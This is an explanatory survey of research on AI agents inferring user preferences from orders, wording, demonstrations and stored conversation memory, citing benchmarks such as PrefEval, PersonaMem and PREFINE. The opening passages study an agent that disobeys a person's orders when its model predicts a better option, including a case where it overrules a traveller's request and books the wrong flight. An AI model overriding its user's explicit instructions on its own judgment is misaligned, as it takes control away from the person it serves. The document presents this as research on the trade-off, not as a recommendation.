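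Milli and colleagues prove that an agent with a correct model of the person, acting on its average estimate of the weights, never does worse in expectation than an obedient one. This holds because obeying is one of the agent's options in every round, and it takes the option with the highest expected score given all the orders so far. In their simulations, the agent's advantage grew as it learned, and it disobeyed more often until it followed only the orders that were best. More erratic people gained more in the end, but the agent took longer to learn their preferences.

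The guarantee fails when the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a traveller wants to leave from the nearest airport, and the agent's features cover only airline and price. If JetBlue has always flown from that airport, the agent concludes that the traveller likes JetBlue. When JetBlue moves to another airport and the traveller asks for Delta, the agent may overrule the request and book JetBlue, whereas an obedient agent would have booked the right flight. In the simulations, agents with missing features could perform worse than obedient ones, while agents with extra, irrelevant features still reached the full advantage over obedient agents and were more obedient before reaching it. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

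A linear reward can cause the same failure with a single feature. Suppose three flights differ only in fare, at $100, $200 and $300, and a traveller distrusts the cheapest but won't pay for the most expensive. A negative price weight makes the $100 flight best, and a positive one makes the $300 flight best. No weight makes the $200 flight better than both, so an agent that acts on its estimate may never book it, even after many requests.

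Milli and colleagues propose a way to check whether an agent's model is missing features. The agent obeys for the first ten rounds. For each order, it estimates weights from that order alone and tests whether they would lead it to choose the option it was ordered to choose. With the right features, they almost always should. If the test often fails, something is probably missing from the model, and the agent should keep obeying. In simulation, this check protected agents with missing features and did not make the others perform worse after the first ten rounds.

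These results come from proofs and simulated people, and they assume there is an order to obey. The traveller in the second week hasn't given one, but a wrong model can still do damage there by making the agent too confident to ask.

### Misjudging the speaker

An agent can have the right features and still misinterpret the words. Suppose the traveller in the example called flight A "the JetBlue flight" only because that was the most convenient label. Next week there are two Delta flights, one cheap and one expensive. The agent that combines evidence from the action and the wording has a slightly negative average estimate of the price weight (−0.14), so it books the cheap one. But if the words were only a label, the percentages from the action alone are right, and the traveller has a 66% chance of preferring the expensive flight. An agent that ignored the wording would have booked the expensive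 flight, with a 14% chance of being wrong.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study the same kind of error with demonstrations instead of words. A *literal* person does what is best, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will teach the robot. Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and thinks yes and no are equally likely. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on grass or pavement equally often, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass. The robot then sees somebody walk on the pavement. It concludes that grass is forbidden with a probability of two thirds if it assumes the person is literal, and with certainty if it assumes the person is pedagogic.

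Milli and Dragan prove that one mistake is never worse than the other. Let U(person, robot) be the score that the two achieve together, where each robot is named after the kind of person it expects. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because the pedagogic person has adjusted to the literal robot. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. Therefore, a robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching does no better, and may do worse, than one that fails to recognize some real teaching.

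They tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. In half of the experiment's conditions, people were asked to teach a learner which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching. But even with people who were, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach behaved more like the pedagogic model than the literal one. In simulations, this variation lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which was still above the literal robot's, so real people must differ from the model in other ways too.

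A model that predicts people better can be worse for working out what they want. Milli and Dragan give an example with two kinds of people. The first kind gives an ambiguous signal once in three signals, and the second kind gives it twice in six. Model 1 correctly predicts that each kind gives it a third of the time, so it assigns the true kinds behind the three ambiguous signals a joint probability of (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model 2 wrongly predicts that the second kind gives it two thirds of the time, so it assigns them 1/3 × (2/3)², or 0.148. Model 2 does better because its error offsets the robot's false assumption that both kinds are equally common, when the second supplied six of the nine signals in the data.

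The flight results seem to show the opposite, since accounting for the wording improved accuracy by several points with real people. But Lin and colleagues trained their speaker model on hundreds of games with the same kind of users, who knew that the assistant had to learn, while Milli and Dragan used a theory of teaching with a few adjusted parameters. A speaker model fitted to one group of users could still mislead an agent that serves another.

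### Asking instead of guessing

An agent that doubts its inference can ask, and the scoring in FlightPref shows when this is worthwhile. When choosing between the cheap JetBlue flight and the expensive Delta one, the agent that used only the action has a 60% chance of an acceptable booking and a 40% chance of a wrong one. Its expected score from guessing is 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 100, or −25, so asking a question, which loses 20 points, is better. The agent that also used the wording expects about +9 from booking JetBlue and doesn't need to ask. Only the human assistants could ask questions in the game, and Lin and colleagues leave teaching their model to do so for later work.

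Knowing when to ask a question depends on knowing the speaker. In a second part of the block-building experiment in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, the models earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 5 to have a question answered. With this scoring, guessing is better than asking only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Guessing was safe with one speaker, who left out details only when the context supplied them. With the other speaker, the guess based on context was wrong for eight of the twelve incomplete instructions.

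| Model | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of these 2025 models asked the unreliable speaker many more questions than the reliable one. But when the researchers asked for confidence ratings instead, GPT-5.1 and Gemini gave clearly lower ratings with the unreliable speaker. People asked the unreliable speaker more questions (on 37% of trials, compared with 28% for the reliable one), even though they got no answers.

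*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method for a robot to work out what to ask a person about. People tend to control the features they care about, which affects how much those features vary from one demonstration to the next. The robot uses this variation to estimate which features it still lacks information about, and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation, a few such demonstrations improved the learned reward. The method assumes that features vary independently, which they often don't. For flights, price and number of stops are often correlated, so an agent using this method might ask about the wrong one.

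A system can also clarify an unclear sentence by combining it with what the person does. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a person physically corrects a semi-autonomous system while speaking. A language model uses the words to estimate which features matter, how their weights should change and how certain those estimates are. "Stay far from the cones!" identifies the feature, but with "Stay away!" the system has to infer it from the correction. *Masked IRL* also uses demonstrations to clarify incomplete instructions. Both methods observe the person's actions directly, so they avoid the errors that Lin and colleagues' listener made when it had to infer from the sentence which flight the user wanted.

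## Whether language-model assistants carry preferences across tasks

A language model can read what a traveller said last week if the text has been saved. Its policy is then π(a | u, h, s), where h is a record of earlier exchanges. The thrifty and the loyal traveller can have different records even when their new requests are identical, and nobody has to choose a list of features in advance. But the model still has to work out which parts of the record matter for the new choice.

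The usual training doesn't ensure that a language-model assistant will carry a user's preferences from one task to another. Developers fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses, which makes it better at carrying out the current request. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, contrast this with knowing when to apply something the user revealed earlier. Developers also train models on people's choices between responses, but Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, point out that this mainly captures the preferences of a population rather than those of an individual user.

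Suppose the thrifty traveller, who will pay up to $200 extra to fly JetBlue, has booked three trips through a chat assistant:

| Trip | JetBlue | Delta | What the traveller said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | $200 | "I'd like the JetBlue flight" |
| 2 | $450 | $200 | "Delta is fine this time" |
| 3 | $250 | $100 | "JetBlue again, please" |

Months later the traveller types "Book me a flight to Boston on Friday". JetBlue costs $500 and Delta $200, so Delta is the right choice. The loyal traveller would have flown JetBlue on all three trips, so this history is enough to distinguish the two travellers.

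### The whole conversation kept in the input

The simplest method is to put every earlier message in front of the new request. The system stores only the transcript, and the model uses attention to retrieve what is relevant. For the Boston flight, the model has to find three short exchanges among everything else the traveller has discussed, then compare the extra cost in each. It could fail by ignoring the exchanges, or by copying the most common choice and booking JetBlue.

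Zhao and colleagues built PrefEval, a benchmark that measures how often models fail to follow a user's preference. Each of its 1,000 pairs contains a preference and a later question whose usual answer would violate it. For example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans, where jazz venues are a popular attraction. Up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated chat separate the two. Another language model grades the answers, and a hand check of 200 of its judgements found 5% wrong.

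When the user stated the preference outright, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% after five turns of conversation. The table gives the percentage of restaurant questions that three stronger models of the time answered in line with a stated preference. Ten turns are about 3,000 tokens, and 300 turns are about 103,000.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
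|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

The reminder is a one-sentence instruction to consider the user's earlier preference, without restating it. Gemini's rise from 7% to 91% therefore shows that after ten turns it could find the preference but usually didn't apply it without the reminder. After 300 turns the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, so they probably had trouble finding the preference as well as applying it.

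PrefEval also includes two kinds of implied preference. In one, the assistant offers several options and the user accepts or rejects some of them, much as the traveller did. In the other, the user mentions the preference in passing, in one sentence of a conversation about something else. Both were harder for the models to follow than stated preferences, even with the reminder. The Claude and Llama models had more trouble with the passing remark, and the Mistral models with the accepted and rejected options.

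Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, used a benchmark called PersonaMem to test whether models can apply a preference to a different kind of task. In one example, a user likes a yoga class because of its fixed weekly schedule and later mentions having no time to cook. The best of four replies suggests weekly meal deliveries. With conversation histories of up to 128,000 tokens, 15 models averaged 72% on questions about why a preference had changed, but 36% when they had to apply a reason to a new situation. Guessing would score 25%. The best models scored 52% overall.

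Accuracy also depended on how many sessions had passed since the user last mentioned the preference, but it did not decline steadily. It averaged 74% after one session, 46% after two and 35% after ten, then rose to 60% after 17 and fell to 37% after 20. Jiang and colleagues connect this to a known weakness of language models, which tend to use the beginning and end of a long input better than the middle.

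### A rule summarised from a few choices

Another method is to have the model turn the user's choices into a general rule and store that. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, did this for a robot that puts away things left on the floor. A person gives a few examples in text:

- yellow shirt: drawer
- dark purple shirt: closet
- white socks: drawer
- black shirt: closet

A language model summarises example placements as a rule that light-colored clothes go in the drawer and dark-colored clothes go in the closet. The model then receives only this summary and a list of new objects. It assigns black socks to the closet and a beige shirt to the drawer.

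Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios, each with two example objects and two new ones for every storage place. The table gives the percentage of new objects that the model put in the right place.

| Information given to the model | New objects placed correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples, only common sense | 45.6 |
| The examples themselves | 78.5 |
| The model's own summary | 91.2 |
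| A summary written by a person | 97.5 |

The model had the same examples in the second and third rows, so the difference of about 13 points comes from writing the rule down first. Given only the examples, the model tended to choose sensible places that didn't follow the person's system. For example, it put the black socks in the drawer with the white ones.

A summary helps only if it goes beyond the examples. An older version of the model, from the GPT-3 family, often just listed the objects it had seen. It placed 84.1% of those objects correctly but only 75.7% of new ones, while the newer version did about equally well on both. On a real robot, the system put away 85.0% of objects correctly. The language model always chose the right place for the category the camera system reported, so the errors came from finding, recognising and handling the objects.

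For the traveller, a good summary would be "Book JetBlue if it costs up to about $150 more, and otherwise the cheaper flight". This rule selects Delta for the Boston trip. Like the reward programs that language models write from demonstrations, it scores new options, and a person can read and correct it. But "Usually flies JetBlue" is also a fair summary of the three bookings, and it would select the $500 flight. Wu and colleagues' test mostly avoids this difficulty, because each scenario follows a sorting system and its examples don't conflict.

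### A stored profile or memory

An assistant that serves someone for years can't keep every message in its input, so many systems keep a separate memory. One design stores old messages and retrieves a few when needed. The agent in *Shopping Companion* (2026) converts each turn of past conversation into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. It searches for turns similar to its query, then opens the conversations they came from to check that the user expressed the preference.

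A search for similar text can miss relevant statements. The request for a flight to Boston resembles "I'd like the JetBlue flight" more closely than "Delta is fine this time", which doesn't mention a flight. A system that retrieves only the sentence about JetBlue would probably book JetBlue.

Another design keeps one short profile and rewrites it as the conversation grows. In PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues divide the history into chunks and compute

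Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

where Cᵢ is the new chunk, Mᵢ₋₁ is the old profile, Mᵢ is the new one and f is the language model. Each chunk has at most 5,000 tokens and the profile at most 2,048. The model answers the final question from the profile alone, so anything it left out is lost. After the first trip, the profile might say that the traveller flies JetBlue. If the model treats the Delta booking as a one-off and leaves it out, the profile no longer shows that price matters.

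The questions in PersonaMem-v2 concern preferences that users mostly imply, for instance in an email they want the assistant to improve. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with a short profile and 53.8% with the full 32,000-token history, which suggests that a short profile can retain most of the useful information. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% with the full history, but Qwen3-4B had trained on 18,000 similar questions about other users, so its lead isn't evidence that profiles work better.

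Language-model assistants often fail to follow a user's preference even when a memory system supplies it. *Leto* (2026) reports PrefEval results for several memory systems, measuring separately how often each system supplied the relevant preference and how often the agent then followed it. The paper's own system, Leto, supplied the preference in 84% of cases, compared with 12% to 69% for the others. When the preference was supplied, the agent followed it 64% of the time with Leto and 32% to 56% of the time with the other systems.

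Newer models have the same trade-off between detail and brevity. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from social-media records, each with about 400,000 tokens of history. When GPT-5.5 used a written memory instead of the full history, its score for personalised answers rose from 46.6% to 57.7%, but its score for finding an old post from a vague description fell from 48.8% to 6.2%. The memory used about 5,000 tokens per request, compared with 417,000 for the full history.

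Results can also differ greatly from one user to another. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether a personal agent remembers how its user likes to work with it. On one of the four kinds of preference it covers, GPT-5.6 Sol with a file-based memory selected the right preference in 50% of tests for one user and 83% for another.

### Finding a sentence or inferring a preference

A model that avoids jazz clubs after reading "I don't like jazz" is applying a stated preference, not inferring one from behaviour. The implied preferences in PersonaMem-v2 require more interpretation. Finding the evidence doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because accuracy didn't improve significantly when Jiang and colleagues removed irrelevant conversations and shortened the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens.

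*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates retrieval from inference more directly, in a test where the assistant must act by filling in the details of a command to another program, such as a flight-booking service. In the main example, a user who has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car says "Book a flight for my trip". The right command sets the flight class to economy, but no earlier conversation involved a flight, so the assistant can't copy the class from one.

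The benchmark has 4,695 such requests. Depending on the request, the missing detail appears in the history several times, once, or never. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for requests with no other clues in the current conversation. Scores fall when an agent omits a detail or gets it wrong.

| Model and method | Detail appears repeatedly | Once | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, full history | 53 | 48 | 21 |
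| Claude Haiku 4.5, full history | 65 | 52 | 14 |
| Average of five models, full history | 49 | 39 | 18 |
| Same, retrieving similar messages | 31 | 30 | 15 |
| Same, Mem0 (stored facts) | 41 | 37 | 16 |
| Same, A-MEM (linked notes) | 64 | 56 | 13 |
| Same, PREFINE (checked summary) | 78 | 72 | 32 |

The difference is clearest with A-MEM, which raised the average score by 15 points when the agent could reuse an old detail but lowered it by 4 when the agent had to infer a new one. Better memory of what a user did therefore does not necessarily help an agent work out what the user wants.

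Retrieving similar messages did worse than supplying the full history in all three cases. Retrieval had improved GPT-4o's accuracy on PersonaMem, but the questions there were often about things the user had said. A request for a flight has little in common with a message about a cheap restaurant, so a search is likely to miss the message.

PREFINE, the method of Yoon and colleagues, extends the idea of a written rule. After each conversation, a language model proposes a description of the user's preference. A second step checks the description against the whole history and sends it back for revision if the evidence doesn't support it. In a comparison using three of the models, unchecked descriptions scored 21.5, the full history scored 29.7, and checked descriptions scored 57.9.

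Even so, PREFINE averaged only 32 when the detail had never appeared. These cases were harder when the history also contained evidence for a different preference. On a related measure that counts only the unstated details, PREFINE then scored 17 and the full history scored 12. The thrifty traveller's history is mixed in this way, with two bookings for JetBlue and one for Delta.

Yoon and colleagues link only one flight class, economy, to a preference, so an agent that always booked economy would get that detail right without inferring anything. Including histories that call for business class would rule this out. The preferences are also broad labels such as "low cost". An agent could infer that label correctly and still not know whether the traveller would pay $100 or $600 extra for JetBlue. Bayesian methods estimate this by keeping probabilities over the weights.

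Tests of shopping agents often combine inference with looking things up and asking questions. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) gives agents 662 shopping tasks whose requirements are spread over the request, a stored profile and answers to questions. The scoring traces each failure to the source of the missed requirement. An agent could do well on the profile part just by reading the profile.

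### Preferences applied where they do not belong

If the traveller asks for a flight for their mother, the memory "Flies JetBlue when the price is reasonable" is still accurate but describes the wrong person. Models often make this kind of mistake. In PersonaMem-v2, they were right about users' own preferences 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to distinguish another person's preferences from the user's.

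Models also seem to use stereotypes to fill gaps in what they know about a user. They scored 48.9% when a user's preference matched the stereotype for that kind of person, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. These figures would probably be closer together if models used only what each user had revealed.

PrefEval can't detect when an assistant applies a preference too widely, because every question in it calls for the preference. *PairPref* (2026) compares the available benchmarks and lists PrefEval as a test of following preferences and OP-Bench as a test of not applying them where they don't belong. PersonaMem-v3 tests both. In one of its examples, an assistant asked to explain how language models work should not begin with the user's taste in food. The table gives scores in percent, and higher is better in every row.

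| Situation | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, written memory | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, written memory | Claude Opus 4.8, searching files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A personalised answer would help | 46.6 | 57.7 | 45.3 | 52.5 | 48.9 |
| A general question needs no personal details | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 87.3 |
| Personal details would be unwelcome | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 83.4 |
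| The user has had a sensitive life event | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 | 73.1 |

With a written memory, GPT-5.5 got better at using preferences but worse at leaving them out when they didn't apply. Gemini improved at both, so adding a memory doesn't necessarily increase over-application. The rows use different scoring checks, so scores are comparable only within a row. GPT-5.5 also helped generate the simulated users, which might make their histories easier for it to interpret.

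An assistant could do well on the last three rows by never using personal information, so a high score for restraint means little on its own. PersonaMem-v3 also tests whether an assistant speaks up without being asked. Opus 4.8 scored 89.4% when there was no reason to interrupt the user, but 10.4% when it should have considered warning about a possible mistake. In one such case, the user's calendar shows a flight from JFK in New York, but the user asks about a train to Newark, which has a different airport. None of the eight combinations of model and memory scored above 12.5% on these warnings.

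Users may also disagree about when a reference to their past is helpful, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward model on users' judgements of when and how memory should affect a reply, rather than setting a fixed rule. Users make these judgements after seeing responses that draw on memory in different ways.
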